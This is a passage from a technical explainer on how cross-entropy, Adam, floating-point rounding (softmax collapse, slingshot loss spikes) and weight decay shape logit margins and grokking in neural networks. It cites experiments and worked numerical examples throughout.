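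With a finite target, an example can also be too far on the correct side. If a third example is added at (3, 1), the weights (1, 0.5) give gaps of 1, 1 and 3.5, and no weights can make all three gaps equal to a target of 1. If the loss is the squared distance from that target, the best weights are (0.27, 0.44), which give gaps of 0.27, 0.88 and 1.24. The third example therefore changes the direction of the weights considerably.

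This compromise is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that looks for the direction in which the classes' averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. If the inputs of one class have their signs flipped, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the resulting data, the direction is Σ⁻¹μ. Beck and colleagues proved that a two-class linear model without a bias reaches this direction in two cases:

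- The flipped inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is any convex function of the logit with a single minimum. (This result is for the average over the whole distribution.)
- The loss is exactly quadratic, and there are more examples than input dimensions. The data can have any distribution.

In the Gaussian case, the logits are Gaussian too, so their mean and standard deviation determine the average loss. At a given mean, a larger standard deviation gives a higher loss. Rescaling the weights changes the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the best direction has the smallest ratio of standard deviation to mean.

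Outside these cases the result is only approximate and can fail. For the three examples above, cross-entropy with a quadratic penalty on the logits leads back to the direction (1, 0.5) as the penalty shrinks to zero. In simulations, Beck and colleagues also found that the direction could deviate when the penalty was very weak and there were few examples, but that with more examples it was stable at much weaker penalties.

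#### Half as many examples

Their sample-complexity result concerns data with one informative direction and random noise in all the others. In the simplest version, the informative coordinate is exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other. With d input dimensions and N examples, both very large, cross-entropy alone generalises perfectly only if N is above 2d. When N is below 2d, a linear model can separate randomly placed points whatever their labels, so it can use the noise to increase its margin on the training set. With any convex logit penalty, N above d is enough.

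Weights along the informative direction alone can put every training logit exactly on its target, and no other solution can improve on that. This solution is unique if N is greater than d, but if N is smaller, the model can also add weights along noise directions whose contributions cancel on all the training examples but not on new ones.

With 1,400 dimensions and 2,000 examples, the model trained without a penalty overfitted, while the model trained with a logit penalty reached perfect test accuracy. When the penalty was weak, the model overfitted first and generalised only much later, which is called grokking.

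Ordinary weight decay did not lower the threshold. However, Beck and colleagues report only one strength of weight decay, and they trained that run for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 20,000 for the main runs with a logit penalty. A much stronger L2 penalty would not have reached perfect accuracy either. It would turn the weights toward the average of the sign-flipped inputs, which still contains some noise. With 1,400 dimensions, 2,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, a classifier using that direction gets about 88% of new examples right.

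When features also vary along the informative direction, as real features do, a logit penalty helps at some noise levels and hurts at others. With the penalty and N above d, test accuracy does not depend on the scale of the noise in the other directions, because the weights can shrink to compensate without increasing the penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy does depend on that scale. Enlarging the uninformative part of the features also lowered accuracy substantially without the penalty, and much less with it, in a linear classifier trained on frozen image features from a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The theory does not cover networks that learn their features while the classifier is being trained.

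## Adam, rounding error and the level at which logits settle

Most networks train with Adam or AdamW in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, whereas the calculations so far assume exact arithmetic and mostly plain gradient descent. Adam keeps the logits growing quickly even when the gradients are tiny. Eventually the correct class's probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, and the correct logit's gradient becomes zero.

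### Why Adam speeds up the growth

As the logit margin m grows, the gradients shrink roughly like e^(−m), so under gradient descent the margin grows only logarithmically. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves a weight about as far as one of 0.1, as long as both are far above ε.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* bounds the resulting speed for two-class linear models trained by Adam without ε. Late in training, the cross-entropy is at most a constant times e^(−γS/4), where S is the sum of the learning rates so far and γ is the largest achievable maximum-coordinate margin. The smallest logit gap therefore grows at least in proportion to S. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the gap grows at least like √t instead of log t.

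Adam's divisor lags behind a falling gradient. At each step, Adam multiplies its old average of squared gradients by a constant β₂ before adding the new value. The divisor is the square root of this average, so it can fall by at most 0.05% per step with the common setting β₂ = 0.999, or 1% with β₂ = 0.98, which is often used in grokking experiments. If the margin rises by more than about 0.0005 per step with β₂ = 0.999, or 0.01 with β₂ = 0.98, the gradient falls faster than the divisor and the steps shrink. This limits how fast the margin can grow steadily, but the growth is still linear. At the maximum steady rate, raising the margin by 10 takes about 20,000 steps with β₂ = 0.999 and 1,000 with β₂ = 0.98. Under gradient descent in the one-weight model, the same rise multiplies the total training time by about 22,000.

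### When the correct logit's gradient rounds to zero

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits. With b digits, the next representable number above 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b), and adding less than half of that spacing to 1 gives exactly 1.

Softmax code runs into this limit because it subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, which prevents overflow. If the correct logit is the largest, its exponential becomes 1 and the wrong classes' exponentials sum to e^(−m). The softmax denominator is then 1 + e^(−m), which rounds to 1 once e^(−m) is below 2^(−b). Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rearranges this condition to m > b log 2 and obtains the thresholds Barron and colleagues had found in numerical experiments.

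| Format | Significant binary digits | Threshold margin | Probability of all wrong classes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Above the threshold, the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1, so the loss and the correct logit's gradient, q_t − 1, are both exactly 0. The wrong logits' gradients stay positive in fp32 until the margin reaches about 88, because each equals a small probability and floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1.

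Barron and colleagues give the example of logits (9, −9, −9) with the first class correct, where the margin is 17.3. The gradient is about (−3.0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸, but standard fp32 code returns zero for the first entry. The entries then no longer sum to zero, so training pushes the wrong logits down without pushing the correct one up. Prieto and colleagues named this failure softmax collapse.

### Growth along the current weights

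Prieto and colleagues argue that networks reach softmax collapse through naive loss minimisation, their term for steps that lower the loss only by multiplying all the logits by a constant. In a homogeneous network, such a step points along the current weight vector. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the actual updates, where 1 means the directions are the same. After the networks had fitted their training data, the similarity rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers.

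To see how softmax collapse affects learning, they trained the two-hidden-layer network described earlier on addition modulo 113, without weight decay and with training sets of different sizes. When trained on 40% of all pairs, the network memorised them and test accuracy stayed at chance. With more pairs, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. The rise stopped earlier with an fp32 softmax than with an fp64 one, so numerical precision alone changed how well the network generalised.

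To test the cause directly, they also took a network that was in the middle of generalising and removed the gradients of the correct classes from epoch 6,000 onwards. Learning stopped, much as it does when collapse occurs naturally.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tested the effect of ordinary rounding differences by comparing runs that started from identical weights but added numbers in a different order. The comparison was between one and four processor threads for 300 seeds, and between a CPU and a GPU for 100. The order affected which runs generalised but had no detectable effect on how many did. Softmax collapse does more harm because its error always has the same sign, removing the upward push on the correct logit.

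#### Replacing the exponential

The first remedy that Prieto and colleagues propose, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For the logits (20, 0), softmax makes the first class 485 million times as probable as the second, while StableMax makes it 21 times as probable. With StableMax, the network learned three tasks without weight decay, including addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the pairs. Its weight norm rose substantially while it generalised, so generalisation on these tasks does not require the norm to fall.

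Larger logits still reduce the loss under StableMax, but the loss falls only as a power of the logits, so they have to become far larger than with softmax to reach the same loss. StableMax's probabilities also change when all the logits shift by the same amount. For example, subtracting 10 from both logits in (20, 0) gives (10, −10) and changes the ratio of the two probabilities from 21 to 121.

StableMax had mixed results on ordinary tasks. Prieto and colleagues used it in place of softmax to train a ResNet-18 on images and GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 but fell from 69.3% to 65.9% on ImageNet, a large image dataset. On WikiText-103, the share of tokens that were among the model's top five guesses fell from 60.5% to 51.9%. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the developers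 of two reasoning models, HRM and TRM, nevertheless chose StableMax for stability. The paper tests versions of StableMax that are closer to the exponential and are meant to recover some of softmax's accuracy.

#### Removing the outward part of the gradient

The second remedy keeps softmax but subtracts the part of the gradient g that lies along the weight vector θ:

g_⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

For example, if θ = (3, 4) and g = (−1, −1), an ordinary step moves along (1, 1) and lengthens the weights. The projected gradient is (−0.16, 0.12), which is perpendicular to θ, so a small step turns the weight vector and barely lengthens it.

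With this projection, SGD took a one-layer transformer to 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay. On ordinary tasks, the projection raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, from 60.0% to 62.7%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered the results on ImageNet and WikiText-103.

Softmax collapse does not require Adam. Prieto and colleagues reproduced it with SGD by dividing the learning rate by the gradient's norm, which, like Adam, keeps the steps large. With plain gradient descent, updates can become so small that rounding leaves the stored weights unchanged before softmax collapse occurs. In fp32, subtracting less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ from a weight of 1 has no effect.

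### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) describe repeated instabilities in networks that had long since fitted their training data. They trained one of these networks, a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters, on modular division, using Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by step 300, but validation accuracy improved only after 100,000 steps. Meanwhile, the norm of the last layer repeatedly grew rapidly and then levelled off, with a spike in the loss between the two phases. They called each cycle a slingshot.

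Validation accuracy often jumped at a slingshot. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ eliminated the slingshots, and the network then failed to generalise within 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues found no slingshots with SGD, and they suspected that the growing weights moved the network into a sharply curved part of the loss surface. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) instead suggests that slingshots come from how adaptive optimisers handle gradients of very different sizes. It also shows that grokking does not require slingshots, since many one-layer transformers with regularisation generalised without them.

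Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to softmax collapse. Computing only the loss in fp64, with the weights still in fp32, was enough to eliminate them. According to their analysis, a slingshot develops as follows:

1. Collapse removes the upward pushes on the correct logits, so the average row of the output matrix drifts in the direction opposite to the average activation vector.
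2. This drift adds a term to the activations' gradient that pushes them further away from the average row.
3. Each vector's growth speeds up the other's, and both grow roughly exponentially as long as the wrong classes' remaining probability changes slowly.
4. Examples close to the decision boundary move fastest. Eventually some of their margins fall below the threshold, and the correct logits' gradients reappear.
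5. Adam's divisor has meanwhile become tiny, so the returning gradients cause a very large step.

Liu and colleagues checked the last step against measurements from a run. The average gradient was about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before a spike, and the returning gradient was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With a learning rate of 0.001 and their settings for Adam's averages, this increase in the gradient should move a weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The measured updates in the output layer were around 10⁻⁵ before the spike and clustered near ±4 × 10⁻⁴ during it.

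They also subtracted the mean of the logits' gradients from each entry so that the gradients summed to zero, which eliminated the spikes. This supports the claim that the unbalanced sum starts the process. Spikes occurred in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four architectures, but not with a ResNet-18, whose probabilities for the wrong classes fell too quickly for exponential growth.

Barron and colleagues explain the final step similarly but add a role for weight decay. While every example is above the threshold, the loss gradients nearly vanish and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. Some examples can then fall back below the threshold after Adam's divisor has become very small. With β₂ = 0.98, the divisor can shrink by a factor of about 24,000 in 1,000 steps, until ε becomes the larger term.

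Rounding doesn't explain every loss spike. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a more general mechanism, in which Adam's average of squared gradients keeps falling after the gradients have started to rise. Liu and colleagues saw spikes that did not depend on numerical precision when they used label smoothing. A LessWrong post, *the slingshot helps with learning*, reports slingshots with AdamW but none with plain Adam, which seems to contradict Thilak and colleagues. The evidence that rounding causes spikes is strongest late in fp32 cross-entropy training, when the loss is almost zero.

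#### Collapse without visible spikes

Training on small batches usually hides the problem, because some examples stay below the threshold and keep Adam's divisor from collapsing. Liu and colleagues trained a VGG11, another convolutional network, for a million steps in batches of 256. About half of the examples had a loss of exactly zero. There was no spike, but the average activation and the logits still grew rapidly. Subtracting the average output row slowed this growth substantially.

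Softmax collapse also occurred in a language model with 110 million parameters. Of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each training step, about 4,000 had exactly zero loss, often because they belonged to fixed phrases such as "example.org". But computing the loss more precisely, in fp64 instead of fp32, made the logits larger. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 with fp64 and 183 with fp32. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal token frequencies, which push the average output row and the activations in the same direction, whereas rounding error pushes them apart.

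### A corrected formula

Barron and colleagues remove softmax collapse without changing the loss or using a more precise format. They rewrite the correct logit's gradient:

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

Standard code computes the left-hand side, where e^(−m) is lost to rounding when added to 1. On the right-hand side, the denominator may still round to 1, but the numerator keeps e^(−m). Code that uses the right-hand side also leaves the correct class out of the sum of exponentials and calls a library function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for tiny x. In fp32, the gradient then remains accurate up to a margin of about 88.

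Maaz tested the first published version of the code on thousands of automatically generated inputs and found that it returned invalid gradients when one logit was so far above the rest that the exponentials of the others all became zero. The same thing happens when a language model masks out future tokens. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and report that the version used in their experiments never had this bug.

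They tested the formula on addition modulo 31, using a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a width of 64 and no normalisation layers. They trained it on half of all pairs for 10,000 full-batch steps of AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. The table compares their results with standard cross-entropy, the zero-sum method of Liu and colleagues, and StableMax, for three values of ε.

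| Loss and format | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margins in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, fp32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 13.0, 15.1, 12.7 |
| Corrected, bf16 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 5.1, 5.6, 5.8 |
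| Standard, fp64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 17.9, 27.4, 30.1 |
| Zero-sum, fp32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 17.0, 18.9, 18.9 |
| StableMax, fp32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 3,200, 5,661, 6,313 |

At Adam's default ε, standard fp32 cross-entropy produced repeated spikes and reached 94% test accuracy, while the corrected version had no spikes and reached 100%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the standard version's accuracy varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds, and each setting had at most five seeds. The margins are clearer evidence, since they stayed below or close to each format's threshold with standard cross-entropy and passed it with the corrected version.

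The zero-sum method subtracts the mean from the logit gradients so that they sum to zero, but this only partly corrects the rounding error. Once the correct logit's gradient has rounded to zero, the subtraction restores only 1/31 of it. The method prevents the spikes but makes learning very slow at high margins, and test accuracy fell below 50% at the two smaller values of ε.

#### Rounding error when copying a teacher

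Barron and colleagues also fixed a related bug in distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's probabilities. When the two networks have identical logits, the gradient should be zero. Standard code computes their probabilities in slightly different ways and subtracts them, which leaves a small rounding error. Adam then enlarges this error as it would a real gradient.

In their test, a student started with the exact weights of a teacher that had learned addition modulo 53, so it should not have moved. After 2,000 steps of Adam in bf16, it had drifted away from the teacher and lost test accuracy. In fp32, the mismatch spiked, then stayed small but non-zero. With the corrected version, which computes the difference between the probabilities directly from the difference between the logits, the student stayed at 100% accuracy.

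### Where the margin settles under AdamW

In the addition experiment, the corrected loss settled at a margin of about 18, although rounding no longer stopped the growth. Barron and colleagues explain this level as a balance between weight decay and ε. When the weights stop changing, Adam's running averages equal the current gradient g and its square, so each weight w satisfies

g/(|g| + ε) + λw = 0

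Solving for the size of the gradient gives

|g| = ελ|w| / (1 − λ|w|)

If λ|w| is well below 1, this is close to ελ|w|, the gradient at which an L2 penalty of strength ελ would balance the loss. Since the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), taking logarithms gives

m ≈ log(1/ε)

The predicted margin is 18.4 at the default ε = 10⁻⁸, 27.6 at 10⁻¹² and 36.8 at 10⁻¹⁶. The measured margins were close, at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. The learning rate and the lengths of Adam's running averages cancel, so they affect only how long the margin takes to reach its level.

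The approximation leaves out the logarithms of λ, of the size of the weights and of the factor relating the gradient to e^(−m). These terms change the margin by a constant. In the one-weight model with λ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the exact balance is at w ≈ 19.8. Gradient descent with an explicit L2 penalty and the same λ balances at w ≈ 3.36, so logits can grow much larger under AdamW for the same λ.

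AdamW also limits the size of each weight to about 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved this for full-batch training without ε, provided that the weights converge. In the one-weight model with λ = 1, this limit keeps the gap just below 1, far below log(1/ε). In a network, many weights contribute to each logit, so the margin can reach 18 while every weight stays well within the limit.

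To check the role of ε, Barron and colleagues also trained with ε = 0, using LaProp, an optimiser similar to Adam. With λ = 1, the margin rose to about 81, where the fp32 gradients became too small to represent. With every positive ε they tested, the margin levelled off near log(1/ε).

Weight decay does not necessarily prevent softmax collapse. At Adam's default ε, weight decay would balance logit growth at 18.4, but standard code reaches the fp32 threshold of 16.6 first. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the balance is at 16.1, below the threshold, and standard fp32 training settles without spikes.

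### Correct arithmetic without weight decay

Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, and with the corrected loss, the margin rose past log(1/ε) in the same addition task. Growth slows beyond that level because Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is 100,000 at common settings. In the one-weight model, the gap takes about a million steps to grow from 18.4 to 25.3. It would take about 7,000 if Adam kept moving the weight by 0.001 per step.

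Barron and colleagues also compared the two losses without weight decay on a harder task, a² + b² modulo 97, with ε = 10⁻¹⁶. Both versions reached about 61% test accuracy. Around step 1,250, the standard version's margin reached the fp32 threshold, and a spike cut its accuracy to 23%. The corrected version continued to 85%. On a³ + b modulo 97, a spike cut the standard version's accuracy from 60% to 21%. The extremely small ε matters because it keeps Adam's steps large well past the threshold.

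These spikes were destructive, whereas those seen by Thilak and colleagues coincided with better generalisation. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to normalisation layers. If a network rescales its activations before the output layer, enlarging the earlier weights does not change the logits. It does make later updates smaller relative to the weights, so a slingshot can act like an accidental reduction in the learning rate.

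Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay helps on such tasks mainly by preventing rounding errors and growth along the current weight direction. The experiments with StableMax and corrected cross-entropy partly support this, because networks without weight decay learned more once their correct-class logits kept receiving gradients. Some of the benefit usually credited to weight decay therefore comes from avoiding or undoing a numerical failure.

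However, better arithmetic did not always make weight decay unnecessary. Prieto and colleagues' networks failed to generalise when trained on only 40% of the pairs, even with an fp64 softmax. On a² + b² modulo 97, networks trained with the corrected loss reached 100% test accuracy with λ = 0.2 and ε = 10⁻¹², compared with 85% without weight decay. Because ε also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay, but it suggests that weight decay does more than prevent rounding errors.

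## How weight decay chooses among solutions that fit equally well

A network can often fit the same training data in several ways that give different predictions on new data. A network trained to add numbers modulo 97, for example, could store each training answer separately or learn a rule for addition. Both solutions classify the training set perfectly and can lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up their logits. Weight decay favors the solution that can produce the same logit gaps with smaller weights.

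Networks sometimes switch from one solution to the other long after they have fitted the data. Lyu, Jin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the sums modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent and weight decay λ = 0.0001 (*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, 2023). Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Power and colleagues had discovered this delayed generalisation in small transformers and named it grokking.

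### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Cross-entropy favours larger logits and weight decay favours smaller weights, so the total loss is lowest when most of the logits come from efficient circuits. They expect grokking when three conditions hold:

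- The network can fit the training data with a memorising circuit, which fails on new data, or with a generalising circuit.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Training then builds the memorising circuit first. The loss can still fall afterwards if the generalising circuit grows and the memorising one shrinks.

Their mathematical model treats each circuit as a fixed table of logits with an adjustable strength, w_G for the generalising circuit and w_M for the memorising one. Both tables agree on the training data, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Let P_G and P_M be the weight norms the circuits need at strength 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying the logits by w takes weights only w^(1/κ) times as large, so the penalty is proportional to

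P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

Suppose P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and the strengths must add up to 10. With κ = 1, the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M², which is lowest at strengths of 8 and 2. With κ = 2, it is w_G + 4w_M, which is lowest when the generalising circuit has strength 10 and the other has 0. Varma and colleagues proved that, in general, the optimum uses only the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more, and every circuit keeps some strength if κ is below 2.

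The theorem describes the global optimum, which training may not reach. When κ is above 2, the first small amount of a new circuit adds more to the penalty than it removes elsewhere. In this model, a network that only memorises is then at a local optimum, which training cannot leave by small steps.

Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their simulation. At this value, the best mixture makes the generalising circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and the test loss then fell. When they made the generalising circuit the less efficient one, the test loss stayed high. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay. The three conditions are therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation assumes them, so it does not show whether real networks meet them.

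### Why memorising costs more as the dataset grows

If a classifier already predicts a new training example correctly, the same weights still work. If it doesn't, the weights have to change, and fitting the example generally takes a larger norm. A memorising circuit gets nearly all new examples wrong, so the norm it needs for a given logit size should rise as the dataset grows. For a circuit that has learned a general rule, that norm should stay constant, because the rule already predicts the new examples correctly.

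With only a few examples, storing the answers probably requires a smaller weight norm than computing them. So there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that this size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, because λ multiplies both circuits' penalties equally.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studies models that combine basic facts to infer new ones. A memorising circuit must store every inferred fact in the training set, while a generalising circuit stores at most two copies of each basic fact. The advantage of generalising therefore depends on the ratio of inferred to basic facts. Enlarging the dataset without changing this ratio did not speed up grokking, but stronger weight decay did.

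Varma and colleagues tested their argument on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. For generalisation, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose logits came almost entirely from the known general method. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same correct logit, but generalising networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, though, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. The correct logit is also an imperfect measure, because adding the same constant to every logit changes it without changing the predicted probabilities.

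### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the theory is right, removing enough training data should reverse grokking, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small part of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks still classified every remaining training example correctly. As the theory predicted, changing the strength of weight decay barely changed how final test accuracy depended on subset size. Most of nine other tasks gave similar results.

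This is a demanding test because training included no new examples that could have overwritten the rule. The rule just became less efficient than storing the few remaining answers.

Near the critical size, the theory allows a network to end up with either one circuit or a mixture, and a mixture should give intermediate test accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for this second outcome, called semi-grokking, by training 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six ended at intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Others stayed there for a while before generalising fully. One network remained at about 55% for ten million epochs (passes through the data), then reached 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

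Six clear cases out of 200 show that semi-grokking exists, but they do little to confirm the theory, which did not require it. The runs also suggest no single critical dataset size. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached 70% test accuracy, while ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The circuits a network learns evidently depend on where training starts. Model size matters too, since *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models needed less data to generalise.

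### Why weight decay switches neurons off

Weight decay also selects among individual neurons. Take a hidden ReLU neuron with input weight a and output weight b. When it is active, it changes the logit by an amount proportional to ab. As in the earlier two-weight model, the penalty for a given product is smallest when |a| = |b|, so

(λ/2)(a² + b²) ≥ λ|ab|

Decay on both layers therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the contribution c = ab.

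The penalty λ|c| has slope λ however small c gets, so a neuron is worth keeping only if raising c from zero initially lowers the loss by more than λ per unit. With an L2 penalty on c, the slope would approach zero as c did, so even a slightly useful contribution would stay above zero.

In the two-weight model, the loss log(1 + e^(−c)) falls at a rate of 1/2 per unit of the gap c when c = 0. The best gap, log((1 − λ)/λ), therefore becomes exactly zero once λ reaches 1/2, whereas a single weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

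| λ | Gap from a single weight | Gap from a neuron with two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

For a neuron with many incoming and outgoing weights, the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors replace |a| and |b|. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, call the equality of these lengths the neural balance theorem. The equality holds at the optimum for every ReLU unit in any network architecture, provided the penalty leaves out the biases. The penalty on a two-layer network then becomes λ times the sum, over all neurons, of the product of the two lengths. Statisticians call this form the group lasso, which tends to set whole groups of weights to zero.

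However, the L1 penalty does not always favour fewer neurons. Replacing a neuron with a = b = 2 by two identical neurons with a = b = √2 changes neither the output nor the sum of squares. In *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) note that solutions with the smallest L1 penalty can have arbitrarily many active neurons. They prove that raising each contribution to a small enough power below 1 before summing gives a penalty whose minimum is the sparsest network. With square roots, for example, one contribution of 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while two contributions of 2 add a total of 2.83.

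Ordinary training also shrinks weights toward zero only gradually, because each decay step multiplies them by a factor slightly below 1. *PathProx* (2022) instead applies the equivalent penalty directly and sets neurons to zero once they are small enough. But *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which long training with ordinary weight decay left deep networks with fewer active neurons.

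#### When sparsity helps and when it hurts

Lyu and colleagues tested this effect on a model that is linear in its inputs but computes each input's effective weight as u² − v². An L2 penalty on u and v becomes an L1 penalty on the effective weights. In one task, only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label, and the training set had 256 examples. The model started from large weights and quickly fitted the training data with a solution that used many inputs and failed on new examples. Weight decay later moved it to a sparse solution with 100% test accuracy.

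In another task, the label depended on a combination of many inputs, with a wide gap between the classes. The early solution classified all test examples correctly, but weight decay then reduced test accuracy to nearly 50%, which is chance. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. Weight decay selects solutions by their norm, so it improves generalisation only if the low-norm solution matches the task.

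#### Low-rank matrices

A similar inequality applies to matrices. If a model uses the product of two matrices, the smallest L2 penalty for a given product is λ times the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values, so weight decay favours low-rank products much as it favours fewer neurons.

Lyu and colleagues used this to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The full table has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of the same row. With squared error, their model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, and their theory predicts that the model fills the unknown entries with zeros at this stage. The test error dropped only after about a million steps. The theory does not guarantee that the solution has the smallest nuclear norm at that transition, but with enough known entries, training eventually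 recovers the table almost exactly.

### Why the change takes so long

Suppose a neuron's two weights are equal, and let s be the rate at which the loss falls per unit of its contribution c. Under gradient flow with weight decay,

dc/dt = 2(s − λ)c

The contribution grows exponentially if s is above λ and shrinks exponentially if s is below λ. A useful circuit that starts very small can therefore take a long time to become noticeable. If the two weights are unequal, the difference between their squares shrinks like e^(−2λt), whereas without decay it would stay constant.

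A worked example with two such circuits reproduces grokking. The memorising circuit adds c_M to the logit gap on the one training example, and the generalising circuit adds 2c_G, so the generalising circuit produces twice the gap with the same weight norm. On new inputs, the memorising circuit raises the logit of a wrong class, so the test gap is 2c_G − c_M. The table gives approximate values for λ = 0.01, starting from c_M = 1 and c_G = 0.000001.

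| Time | c_M | c_G | Training gap | Test gap | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.60 | 0.0002 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 9.2 |
| 500 | 4.02 | 0.36 | 4.7 | −3.3 | 8.8 |
| 600 | 2.66 | 1.15 | 5.0 | −0.4 | 7.6 |
| 700 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 2.61 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

The memorising circuit stops growing when s falls to λ. At that point, each unit of the generalising circuit still lowers the loss by 2λ, so this circuit grows like e^(2λt). The test gap becomes positive at about t = 610, after the training gap has hardly changed for hundreds of time units. With λ = 0.001, the test gap becomes positive at about t = 5,900.

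Lyu and colleagues proved a similar dependence on λ for smooth homogeneous networks with large initial weights. If the initial weights are α times an ordinary size, the transition comes at about

t = (log α)/λ

While the weights are very large, tiny changes in their direction are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt). Once they reach ordinary size, the network must change its features to fit the data with a small norm. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) likewise finds that 1/λ sets the time scale of generalisation in an exactly solvable linear model.

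Measurements with AdamW roughly agree. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. Raising the decay strength λ 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0, cut the time to generalise 13-fold, from 1,090 epochs to 83. Below a threshold of about λ = 0.016, few networks generalised before training ended. This threshold probably depends on how long training lasts, since weaker decay lengthens the delay. With λ = 10, the attention heads all became identical and the networks failed.

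When Verma continued training to 20,000 epochs, 4 of 20 networks lost the accuracy they had gained by generalising. The theory of circuit efficiency does not predict this loss when the dataset stays the same.

#### Large networks memorise faster

The delay also depends on how quickly a network can memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long transformers of different sizes took to fit random labels and how long they took to generalise on modular division with the same number of training examples. Small models generalised without any delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set.

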